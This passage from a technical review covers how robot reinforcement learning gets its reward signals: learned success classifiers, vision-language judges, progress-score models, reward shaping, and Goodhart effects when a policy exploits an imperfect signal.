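Singh and colleagues conclude that the problem disappears only if the negative examples cover every state the robot could reach. Nobody can photograph every way of failing to put a book on a shelf, so researchers have tried to find the missing negatives during training.

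### Using the policy's own attempts as negatives

Fu and colleagues proposed a method called VICE, in which the classifier keeps learning alongside the policy. The user supplies only examples of success. VICE fits a model $p_\theta$ of the states and actions that occur when the event *e*, success, has happened, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}\big[\log p_\theta(s,a \mid e=1)\big].$$

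Minimising this loss makes the examples more probable under the model. Since probabilities have to add up to 1, the model must also make other states and actions less probable, and calculating by how much requires samples from the model. These are hard to draw directly, so VICE trains the policy to supply them. It then trains a *discriminator*, a classifier that separates the user's examples from the policy's samples:

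$$D_\theta(s,a) = \frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a) + \pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in state *s*. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator to label the user's examples 1 and everything the policy recorded 0.
3. Improve the policy with the reward $\log D_\theta - \log(1-D_\theta)$, which simplifies to $\log p_\theta(s,a) - \log \pi(a\mid s)$.

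The term $\log p_\theta$ is high where the robot's state resembles a success, and $-\log\pi$ encourages varied actions. If the policy finds a state that the discriminator misclassifies as a success, it visits that state more often. The discriminator then trains on those visits as negatives, which lowers the reward there.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier on three simulated tasks. They also trained a policy on the true success signal. They measured each policy by its final distance from the goal, which doesn't depend on any classifier. The table shows this distance averaged over five runs with the every-step reward; lower is better.

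| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a point through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walk a four-legged "ant" to a goal | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Push a cylinder to a goal | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ant starts 3 m from its goal, so the fixed classifier brought it only slightly closer. Under the rule that requires success once, the ant trained with the fixed classifier ended 3.93 m away on average, farther than it started. VICE did better than the true signal on two tasks because the true signal gave no reward until the robot reached the goal region, while the VICE reward increased as the robot approached. The ant results varied widely between runs, especially with the true signal, so the size of VICE's advantage on that task is uncertain.

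VICE has a cost that grows as the policy improves. It labels everything the policy does as negative, and some of those attempts are real successes. Suppose a plain classifier trains on equal numbers of positives and negatives, and a share *q* of the negatives are successes that look just like the user's examples. The best probability it can give such an image is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+q}.$$

*p* is 1 when the policy never succeeds, 0.67 when half of its images show success, and 0.5 when all of them do. Images of clear failures stay near 0, so the policy still gains by succeeding, but it gains less as it succeeds more often. The policy term in the VICE discriminator is meant to correct for this, and in theory the score recovers the log-probability of success once training has converged.

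Successes that look different from the examples are a bigger problem. If every example shows a book in the left-hand slot and the robot puts it in the right-hand one, that image appears only among the negatives, so the discriminator learns to reject a good result. A large and varied set of examples makes this less likely but takes work to collect. VICE used 1,000 success examples for the maze and 10,000 for pushing the cylinder.

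### Asking a person about likely successes

Singh and colleagues reduced the number of examples to 80 photographs per task and asked a person about a few more images during training. At fixed intervals, the software picks one state *k* from all those the robot has visited since the last question:

$$k = \arg\max_t \, \log p(\text{success} \mid s_t).$$

After the person answers yes or no, the image is added to the training data and the classifier is trained a little further. A more common approach in machine learning is to ask about the images the classifier is least certain of. This worked less well in the experiments, because it uses questions to improve accuracy everywhere rather than to correct the false positives that the policy exploits.

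They also combined the questions with VICE. Without VICE, a "no" trains the classifier to reject a state it had misclassified as a success. With VICE, every visited state is already labelled a negative, so a "no" changes nothing, but a "yes" adds a real success to the positives. This partly corrects the labelling problem described above.

The researchers trained a real arm on three tasks, with a camera image as its only input, and tested each resulting policy ten times.

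| Task | Questions | Robot time | Fixed classifier | VICE only | Questions only | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The fixed classifier failed completely on all three tasks. Each remedy alone worked on some tasks but not others, with no obvious pattern. Simulated versions of the tasks suggest that chance played a part, because repeated runs of either remedy alone on the same task often gave very different results, while runs of the combined method were more consistent. The person was asked about less than half a percent of the states the robot visited, so this took little effort.

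The questioning rule does little to correct false negatives. If the classifier gives a real success a low score, the person will probably never see that image, and the robot may avoid a good way of doing the task.

### From research method to standard practice

These methods date from 2018 and 2019, and later software made them easier to use. SERL, a free package for training real robot arms, lets the user choose between a hand-written reward, a plain classifier and VICE. Luo and colleagues used it to train an arm to press a cable into a clip and to move an object between two bins, with a plain classifier as the reward for each task. Training took 31 minutes for the cable task and 105 minutes for the bin task, in which the robot learned one policy to move the object and another to return it. The policies succeeded in all 100 tests of each task.

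A plain classifier worked in the SERL experiments even though it had failed in every real-robot task five years earlier, probably because the policies had less opportunity to explore. They started from 20 human demonstrations per task, which showed the robot what success looked like from the beginning. The cable policy also trained for only half an hour, with starting positions in a 20 cm square. The experiments don't isolate these factors, so this explanation is only plausible. If it is right, policies would exploit the classifier more when they train for longer or have more room to move.

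HIL-SERL (2025) builds on the same approach and lets a person take over and correct the robot during training. According to *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), HIL-SERL uses a small image network as a binary success classifier. But when Liu and colleagues trained a real arm with HIL-SERL, the reward they set out to replace came from a person pressing a key to mark a success. Marking each attempt by hand is practical when training takes an hour or two, and it avoids the errors of a learned classifier, though people make mistakes too.

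By 2026, robotics labs were judging success with small single-task classifiers, human keypresses, and vision-language models that can judge many tasks. Some of these vision-language models output a graded progress score instead of a success-or-failure verdict, which raises separate problems.

### Vision-language models as success classifiers

A small classifier usually handles one task seen from one camera position. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova et al., 2023) tested whether a vision-language model would be more flexible. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, a 2022 model, on videos that people had labelled. The model received an eight-frame clip and a question, such as whether the robot had inserted a medium gear, and answered yes or no. An attempt counted as successful only if the answer was "no" for its first clip and "yes"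 for its last, so the robot got no credit for a gear already in place.

The researchers compared the VLM with small image classifiers, one for each of six tasks in which a real arm inserted or removed gears. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so guessing scores 50%. Averaged over the six tasks, the results were:

| Test condition | Separate classifiers | Fine-tuned VLM |
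|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 98.3% | 89.7% |
| Different camera position | 65.7% | 83.8% |
| Extra objects in the scene | 87.6% | 88.8% |

Moving the camera made some of the small classifiers almost useless. Two of them fell to about 51% and 53% on inserting gears, while the VLM stayed near 90% on the same tasks. The first row overstates how well both methods perform on new episodes, because its test set contained all the training episodes as well as 2,076 new ones.

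The VLM did worse on unfamiliar tasks. In a simulated household, it scored 83.4% on new attempts at familiar tasks, close to the 88% that human raters achieved. On tasks absent from its training data, it scored 59.3%, and a classifier built for that environment scored 49.9%. On everyday videos filmed with wearable cameras, the VLM scored 62%.

Like plain accuracy, balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives. A model that accepts every success and 10% of failures scores 95%. A model that accepts 90% of successes and no failures gets the same score, although it is much safer as a reward.

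Du and colleagues trained policies with their classifier by having the VLM pick out successful human demonstrations for the policies to imitate. The resulting policies succeeded in 55% to 75% of 20 attempts per task. This method gave the policies little scope to exploit the VLM's mistakes, because people had recorded the demonstrations beforehand. The researchers recommend studying false positives and reward hacking before using such a model as a reward for learning policies.

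### Calling a VLM only when success is plausible

Flamingo needed fine-tuning to beat chance in the simulated household. The VLMs of 2026 are much stronger, and Liu and colleagues used one, GPT-5.5, without fine-tuning it. Its accuracy depended heavily on which images it received. In a simulated tap-closing task, it judged 100% of images correctly when it also had pictures of the starting state and of a completed task, and 42% without them.

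The VLM's accuracy also depended on the position of the arm. When the arm was close to where it would be in an expert demonstration, the VLM judged every success and failure correctly. With the arm elsewhere, it recognised only 20% of successes and rejected 80% of failures. It therefore answered "yes" to one image in five whether or not the tap was closed, so its answers didn't help distinguish success from failure.

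Their method, VLMeg, therefore asks the VLM only about images that it is likely to judge well. It works in five steps:

1. Before training, the developers fine-tune a video generator on three to five expert videos of the task.
2. At the start of each attempt, the generator receives the current camera image and produces a video of the task being completed from there.
3. During the attempt, a small network compares every camera image with the last part of the generated video. If no image reaches a similarity of 0.95, the attempt earns no success reward and the VLM isn't called.
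4. Otherwise, the software selects the most similar image after the attempt ends. The VLM receives it with the starting image, the final generated frame and the task description, and answers 1 or 0.
5. Every step of the attempt earns ten times that answer, plus a smaller graded reward for resembling the generated video.

The graded reward helps the policy find promising states early in training, when it almost never succeeds. On its own, this reward could be high for attempts in which the arm copied the expert's movement but did not move the object as required. The VLM's verdict separates those attempts from real successes. Querying the VLM on the last image of every attempt required more calls than selecting an image and worked worse, because the arm may block the view at the end.

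Liu and colleagues report that VLMeg outperformed five VLM-based reward methods on 12 simulated tasks. The choice of VLM made a large difference, and an open model with 8 billion parameters did much worse than GPT-5.5. On a real arm, VLMeg learned to close a drawer, pick up an apple and stack a cube. People still stepped in to guide the robot, though less often as training went on. The only other reward tried on the real arm was RoboReward, a VLM trained to score progress, which had trouble telling near-successes from successes. VLMeg was not compared there with a small classifier like HIL-SERL's, so it is unclear whether its added complexity is justified for a single task.

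Restricting the VLM to familiar-looking images leaves fewer states in which a policy can exploit its mistakes, but it introduces other errors. An attempt that succeeds in an unusual way, with the arm in a different position from the generated video, earns no success reward. The selection step can also produce false positives even when the VLM classifies the image correctly. If a cube rests on the stack for a moment and then falls off, the best-matching image may come from before the fall. The VLM would correctly classify the cube as stacked, and the policy would earn the full reward even though the cube ended up on the table.

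## How is task progress scored, and what does the score leave out?

Progress scores usually run from 0 to 1. Most of the models that produce them are trained on videos of successful attempts, with labels that rise from the first frame to the last. The scores are less reliable on attempts that stall, go backwards or involve the wrong object, and a policy in training produces many of those.

### Why a verdict at the end teaches slowly

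In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to put a toy monkey on a towel. The starting policy succeeded in 5% of attempts. Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, which allows at least 86 attempts. If the policy never improved, about four of those would succeed. With a success-or-failure reward, the other 82 would all earn 0, whether the arm dropped the monkey beside the towel or never touched it. Even when an attempt succeeds, the reward doesn't show which steps mattered. As Zhang and colleagues put it, a final signal can't distinguish an action that advances the task from one that changes nothing or undoes earlier work.

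A progress score can help by giving partial credit at the end of an attempt, feedback at every step, or both. Lee and colleagues tested partial credit on three simulated tasks. They fine-tuned a VLM to take a whole attempt as input and predict whether it succeeded, its progress on a continuous scale, or its progress in five grades. Policies trained on either kind of predicted progress learned nearly as fast as those trained on the simulator's true success signal, and much faster than those trained on predicted success.

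The true success signal worked well, so its yes-or-no form can't have been the main obstacle. The main obstacle was probably the errors in the learned version. A wrong yes-or-no judgment can turn a full reward into nothing, while a wrong progress score is often off by only one or two. These policies had also learned from demonstrations first, so they succeeded more often than a robot starting from scratch would.

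### Elapsed time as a label

The cheapest labels come from the position of a frame in a successful video. If the video has *T* frames, frame *t* gets the label

$$v_t = \frac{t-1}{T-1},$$

which is 0 for the first frame and 1 for the last. Nobody has to annotate anything, so developers can label hundreds of thousands of videos this way. The formula assumes that every frame advances the task by the same amount. In a 101-frame video where the robot spends 30 frames failing to grasp a cup, the label rises by 0.3 during those 30 frames.

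*Grana* (2026) gives an example of a label that doesn't count elapsed time as progress. A robot has finished six of nine subtasks when it loses the screw it should insert next. Over the next 19 seconds, it picks up a drill, carries it to the empty hole, puts it back and reaches for the screw again. The label stays at 6/9 throughout, then rises to 7/9 as the robot inserts the screw. A label based on elapsed time would have risen about halfway to 7/9 during those 19 seconds.

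Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ProcVLM*, build labels of this kind automatically. A large VLM divides each video into *K* subtasks. If subtask *k* takes $d_k$ of the video's *T* frames, its weight is

$$w_k = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{K d_k}{T},\ 0.75,\ 1.25\right),$$

where "clip" raises values below 0.75 to 0.75 and lowers values above 1.25 to 1.25. The subtask's share of total progress is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For example, three subtasks that take 10%, 30% and 60% of the video get 26%, 31% and 43% of the progress. Within a subtask, the label rises faster when consecutive frames differ more.

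The clipping stops one slow step from taking up most of the scale. However, a failed grasp within a subtask still raises the label, because it also changes the image. ProcVLM, the model trained on these labels, writes out the remaining actions before giving its score. (SOLE-R1, another progress model, also reasons in writing.) Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that the score can rise smoothly for the wrong procedure if ProcVLM lists the wrong actions.

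Progress labels from successful videos almost never fall, so a model trained on them gets little training in lowering its score after a mistake. A common remedy is to play part of a successful video backwards and give it falling labels. This trains the model to lower its score when progress is lost, but real mistakes look different from reversed successes. For example, a reversed video might show the gripper carrying a cup smoothly back to the table, when a robot making a mistake might drop it.

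### Scores from models that never trained on progress

Some methods skip the labels and use a general-purpose model as it is. The oldest of these rely on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions by turning both into lists of numbers. The reward is the similarity between the two lists,

$$r(s) = \cos\big(f(s),\, g(\text{instruction})\big),$$

where *f* encodes the camera image and *g* the text. A picture of a gripper at a drawer handle may match "open the middle drawer" quite well while the drawer is still shut. Zhang and colleagues regard the result as a rough indication of relevance rather than a calibrated measure of progress. A related method compares the current image with a picture of the goal, and it can lower the score when the robot backs away to get a better grip.

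Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, ask a VLM whether the video so far shows a robot completing the task. They don't use its written answer. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next word, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "True":

$$r_t = \log p(\text{"True"} \mid \text{frames } 1 \text{ to } t,\ \text{instruction}).$$

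Repeating the question for longer and longer portions of the video produces a progress curve. Chen and colleagues chose this approach because open VLMs are poor at giving sensible percentages, even when their internal probabilities change correctly as the task advances.

To compare curves, Chen and colleagues rescale each one so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This hides failure, because the rescaled curve climbs to 1 even if the probability of "True" rises only from 0.1% to 1% during a failed attempt. Only the original values show that the probability stayed low. They therefore use the original values to detect success and the rescaled ones to study the shape of the curve.

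They also used TOPReward to choose which parts of human demonstrations a policy should imitate most closely. Steps that raised the score received more weight, up to a limit. This outperformed ordinary imitation on six real-robot tasks. In the best cases, it succeeded in 10 out of 10 attempts, compared with 7 for ordinary imitation. As when Du and colleagues filtered demonstrations, the policy had little opportunity to exploit the score.

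### RoboReward and its five grades

Lee and colleagues used a rubric that judges the final state of an attempt:

| Grade | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the task |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements missed |
| 4 | One minor requirement missed |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

Public robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so the researchers made more examples of the lower grades from successful videos in two ways. *Counterfactual relabelling* pairs a video with a different instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets a 5 for that instruction, a middling grade for putting the pepper on a shelf, and a 1 for cleaning the pot. *Negative clipping* cuts the video short under its original instruction. The researchers added real attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people score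 robot policies, and fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, on about 45,000 examples.

They then tested 22 VLMs on 2,831 videos whose grades a person had checked. They measured *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the predicted and correct grades. If all five grades were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The table shows selected results and lists the RoboArena videos separately because their failures are real.

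| Model | Average over all datasets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (last place) | 1.607 | 1.443 |

Newer models have lower errors than these. *FLORA* (2026) reports an error of 0.554 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.400 for its own reward model, compared with the same 0.665 for RoboReward. Those figures come from FLORA's developers.

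The artificial failures account for much of RoboReward's advantage on this test. Without them, the 4B model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. On RoboArena, leaving them out made little difference (0.797 without them, 0.806 with them). Lee and colleagues favour the explanation that RoboArena uses a single type of robot, so its own training examples were enough. But most of the other test videos got their failures from the same relabelling and clipping as the training data, so the improvement doesn't show how well RoboReward would recognise real failures on those other robots.

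Like the accuracy figures for success classifiers, mean absolute error can hide false positives. An error of 0.4 could mean that a model is one grade off on 40% of attempts, or that it gives a 5 to complete failures on 10% of attempts and grades the rest correctly.

Lee and colleagues then used RoboReward 8B to train a real robot arm and compared it with a human judge and another model as sources of reward. The human gave 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, while both models graded attempts from 1 to 5. All rewards came at the end of the attempt, and each success rate below comes from 20 trials.

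| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

The most accurate judge produced the best policies, even though it gave no partial credit. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 made mistakes that a person would easily spot. It gave a 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, and its description of the video included the gripper grasping the handle and pulling. It gave a 2 to an attempt that opened the drawer, and a 5 to one in which the arm was still holding the monkey above the towel.

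### Robometer and comparisons between attempts

RoboReward grades a finished attempt. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) wanted to score every frame. Failed attempts are difficult to label this way because it takes a lot of work to decide how much of the task the robot has completed at each moment. It is much easier to say that a failed attempt is worse than a successful one, and most datasets already record which attempts succeeded.

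Robometer is a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter VLM that learns from both kinds of information. Its training minimises the sum of three losses,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}.$$

The progress loss uses elapsed time, *t*/*T*, as the label for successful videos. The success loss teaches the model to output 1 at the last frame of a success and 0 before it. For the preference loss, the model takes two videos and one instruction and outputs a number *z* that should be high if the first video does better. When the first video really is better, the loss is

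$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and when the second is better, it is $-\log(1-\sigma(z))$. Preferences alone would only put attempts in order, so Robometer needs the progress labels to fix the scale.

There are three kinds of video pairs. Some contrast a success with a failure, or a more complete attempt with a less complete one. Others contrast a normal video with one that runs partly backwards. The third kind combines videos of two different tasks but shows the model only one of the instructions. The video that doesn't match the instruction gets a progress label of 0 throughout, which teaches the model that doing the wrong task well doesn't count as progress. The training data contain more than a million attempts by 21 types of robot, including many failures that had no progress labels.

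To test Robometer in reinforcement learning, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used a general-purpose robot policy called π0. They left π0 itself unchanged and trained a second, smaller policy to steer it. Training worked as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task, for at most 240 steps.
2. If Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6, the attempt ends and counts as a success.
3. Robometer scores the recorded steps in the background, and the steering policy trains on those scores.
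4. A person puts the objects back, and the robot tries again.

With Robometer as the reward, the robot's success rate at moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table rose from 20% to 85% after 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes. With RoboReward 4B, it reached 55%. In a two-stage task, where the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

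The researchers trace much of the difference to one kind of false positive. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot did something unrelated to the instruction, such as picking up the wrong object. This ended the attempt early and rewarded the policy for the wrong behaviour. RoboReward's rubric gives such attempts a 1, and its training included mismatched instructions, but neither prevented the problem. The comparison is a little unfair to RoboReward, which was trained to score whole attempts and was used here on unfinished ones. Robometer can have a similar problem, since the drawer study found that training against it could increase wrong-object failures.

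### Why putting frames in order is a weak test

Many studies evaluate progress scores by *value-order correlation* (VOC), which measures how closely the scores follow the order of the frames:

$$\text{VOC} = \text{corr}\big((1, 2, \dots, T),\ (s_1, s_2, \dots, s_T)\big).$$

A score that rises steadily gets 1, and one that falls steadily gets −1. The test needs no labels beyond the order of the frames. Chen and colleagues use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, while Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues use the Pearson correlation.

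Results can also vary widely between test sets. TOPReward with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.94 in its developers' test on 497 successful attempts, and Robometer scored 0.86. In Robometer's test on unfamiliar robots and scenes, TOPReward with a Qwen model of the same size scored 0.40 and Robometer scored 0.94. The choice of correlation doesn't explain the difference between TOPReward's two scores, because its Pearson correlation in its developers' test was 0.92. The prompt might explain it, since Chen and colleagues found that putting their question in a chat format could make the scores much worse.

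General-purpose models have improved quickly on this measure. *ProcVLM* reports 0.52 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.81 for its own model. *FLORA* reports 0.989 for both GPT-6 Astra and its own model on the familiar kinds of data in Robometer's benchmark, which leaves almost no room for improvement there.

But a high VOC is easy to misread. A score based only on elapsed time would get a perfect 1 because it always rises. The videos in these tests also end in success, so the tests don't measure whether the score stays low when the robot fails. Chen and colleagues point out that a score computed without the instruction can do as well as one that uses it, so they also test whether each video scores highest with its own instruction.

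Robometer's experiments show that a model's VOC can be a poor guide to how well it recognises failure. The table also gives *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of pairs of attempts at the same task that the model ranks correctly, minus the share it ranks wrongly. The last column shows how much higher the average final score is for successes than for failures.

| Test set and model | VOC | Kendall's tau | Success minus failure |
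|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90: progress labels only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| LIBERO-90: with preferences | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| LIBERO-90: with preferences and failed attempts | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| RoboFAC: Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned on RoboFAC | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| RoboFAC: Robometer, not fine-tuned on RoboFAC | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

On LIBERO-90, a set of simulated tasks, adding preferences made the model worse at ordering frames but better at ranking attempts. On RoboFAC, a dataset of robot failures and corrections, the fine-tuned Qwen model had the higher VOC but gave successes and failures almost the same final score. A policy trained on that score would gain very little by finishing the task. On two LIBERO-90 tasks, policies learned fastest with the version of Robometer also trained on failures.

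### What happens when the robot makes a mistake

Two benchmarks from October 2026 test progress scores on attempts that go wrong. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, recorded 3,156 attempts at two tasks, handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles. People marked the stages of each attempt and the exact frames where errors occurred, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. The progress label rises during normal work, falls during an error, and then rises again.

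How far it falls is a convention. If progress stands at *v* when an error lasting *L* frames begins, and had been rising by α per frame, the label falls by

$$\beta = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{v}{L}\right)$$

per frame. The average error in the bottle task lasts 55 frames, and the average attempt has about 580, so a typical error costs roughly a tenth of the total progress. A dropped bottle may in fact send the robot back to the beginning.

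Wang and colleagues also built REMORA, a progress model that addresses a problem with averaging. If a robot has to open a drawer, take something out and close it again, a half-open drawer could mean progress of 0.25 or 0.75. Robometer and similar models predict a probability for each level of progress and report the average, which here could be 0.5, the value for a fully open drawer. REMORA keeps a memory of earlier frames and picks the likely value closest to its previous estimate. Wang and colleagues report that it followed the labels more accurately than SARM, an earlier model that also uses stages.

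Errors make up about 3% of the benchmark's labelled frames in the bottle task and less than 0.1% in the parcel task, so a good average on parcels is almost no evidence of how well a model handles them. Every attempt also ends in success, so the benchmark can't test how a model performs when the robot never recovers.

*RoboValue* (2026) includes failed recoveries. Several models, including TOPReward and FLORA's, were better at raising their scores when the robot tried to correct a mistake than at lowering them when the correction failed. They apparently detect a recovery attempt without detecting whether it worked. Robometer was relatively good at recognising successful recoveries, but in one failed attempt that the study shows in detail, its score rose both during the original mistake and after the failed correction.

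Liang, Lin and colleagues found similar results in a larger comparison of 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best models' final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones. Scores during an attempt tracked how long it had been running more closely than the actual state of the task. RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress. None of the models indicated when the camera view lacked the information needed to judge the task.

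### Turning progress into a reward

Even a perfectly accurate progress score can teach the wrong behaviour if the reward uses it badly. Suppose an attempt lasts at most 100 steps and ends as soon as the robot succeeds, and every useful step adds 0.05 to progress. The simplest reward is the current progress score, paid at every step. A robot that finishes in 20 steps earns

$$0.05 + 0.10 + \dots + 1.00 = 10.5.$$

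A robot that stops at 0.8 after 16 steps and waits for the other 84 earns

$$(0.05 + 0.10 + \dots + 0.80) + 84 \times 0.8 = 6.8 + 67.2 = 74.0.$$

Waiting yields seven times as much reward as finishing, because the rewards stop at success. Discounting later rewards doesn't solve this. With γ = 0.99, waiting still yields 45 and finishing 9.3. Without discounting, finishing would be the better choice only if success added a bonus of more than 63.5.

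A better rule pays the *change* in progress, $p_t - p_{t-1}$, where $p_t$ is the score after step *t*. The payments then add up to the final score minus the starting score:

| Reward at each step | Finish in 20 steps | Stop at 0.8 and wait |
|---|---|---|
| Current progress | 10.5 | 74.0 |
| Change in progress | 1.0 | 0.8 |

A robot no longer gains reward by moving back and forth, as long as the score falls when it loses progress. If a model raises the score for attempted corrections but doesn't lower it when they fail, it would still reward a robot for repeatedly dropping and retrieving an object, at least until the score reached 1.

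Stopping at 0.8 also remains attractive when the last step is risky. Suppose the final move succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise knocks everything over, which returns progress to 0. Trying it scores 0.7 on average and stopping scores 0.8, even though the robot should always try if only complete success matters.

*Potential-based shaping* removes this distortion. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that developers can add a certain kind of extra reward without changing which policy is best. They keep the true reward and add

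$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for each step from state *s* to state *s′*. The *potential* Φ can be any function of the state, including a progress score. Over an attempt of *T* steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is set to 0 when the attempt ends, the extra reward adds up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which doesn't depend on what the robot did. It still gives feedback along the way, but it doesn't change how policies rank overall. In the risky example, with a true reward of 1 for success and no discounting, trying the last step earns 0.7 on average and waiting earns 0.

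The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The true reward has to stay in place. Without it, every policy would earn the same total.
- The factor γ has to match the one the learning algorithm uses.
- The potential must depend on the state and not on the action. If the progress model needs earlier frames, they have to count as part of the state. A score rescaled after each attempt, like TOPReward's curves, doesn't qualify because the same state can receive different values in different attempts.
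- The potential has to be 0 at every ending, including when time runs out.

Rewarding only the change in progress violates the first and last of these conditions. It rewards a high final score, so a false positive at the end gets as much reward as a real success.

The theorem guarantees only that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so a misleading progress score can still slow learning or leave the robot stuck with a poor policy. It also assumes a true reward, which real robots usually lack, so developers use a success classifier instead. Shaping then preserves whichever policy earns the most reward from the classifier, even if it does so by triggering false positives.

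## Why does stronger optimisation pull an imperfect signal away from the goal?

A robot can earn a higher score by doing the task better or by making attempts that the signal overrates. Stronger optimisation favours both, and past some point the overrated attempts can replace the good ones. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways this can happen. A high score may be partly luck, the robot may reach states that the signal's training data did not cover, its actions may break the link between signal and goal, or a search may seek out the signal's errors. Several of these can occur in one training run, but they need different remedies.

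### Selection on noise

Suppose a robot tries several grasps and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score *x* is the true value *G* of the grasp plus an independent error ε. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the covariance of *G* and *x* is var(*G*), and the variance of *x* is var(*G*) + var(ε). The expected true value of a grasp with score *x* is *x* times the ratio of these two quantities:

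$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid x] = x \cdot \frac{\text{var}(G)}{\text{var}(G)+\text{var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

If the signal's error and the true value have equal variances, a grasp that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than average. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, the grasp is on average only half a point better. The table shows what happens with equal variances as the robot chooses from more grasps. Its figures are in standard deviations of the true value.

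| Grasps to choose from | Top score | True value of the chosen grasp | True value with a perfect signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

When a proxy's error is normally distributed and independent of the true value, stronger optimisation makes the proxy increasingly overstate the true value, but the true value keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) concludes that if the true value falls as the proxy rises, something other than this kind of error must be contributing.

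*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest mechanism to deal with, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. If every score has the same error variance, the correction lowers the expected value of the top grasp without changing which grasp that is. It can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A grasp seen through a half-blocked camera scores 2.0 with an error variance of 1, and one in clear view scores 1.6 with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected true values are 1.0 and 1.28, so the robot should choose the grasp with the lower score.

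The effect of stronger optimisation depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) allow normally distributed errors to be correlated with the true value. If the true value varies more than the error, selecting for higher scores still raises the true value without limit, even though the two become almost uncorrelated among the highest scores.

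Rare but very large errors are more damaging. Suppose a depth camera measures how far a drawer has opened, and in one attempt in 1,000 a reflection makes the handle appear two metres away. If the robot keeps the attempt with the highest measurement out of 10, it picks one with this error 1% of the time. With 1,000 attempts it does so 63% of the time, and with 5,000 attempts 99% of the time. Attempts with the error are no better than average, so by then selection has almost no benefit.

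Stronger optimisation can even lower the true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that, among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value if extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme true values. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur mainly when the true value is low. Selecting for higher scores then drives the true value towards its minimum. In one version, doubling the required score cuts the expected true value to a quarter.

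### States outside the training data

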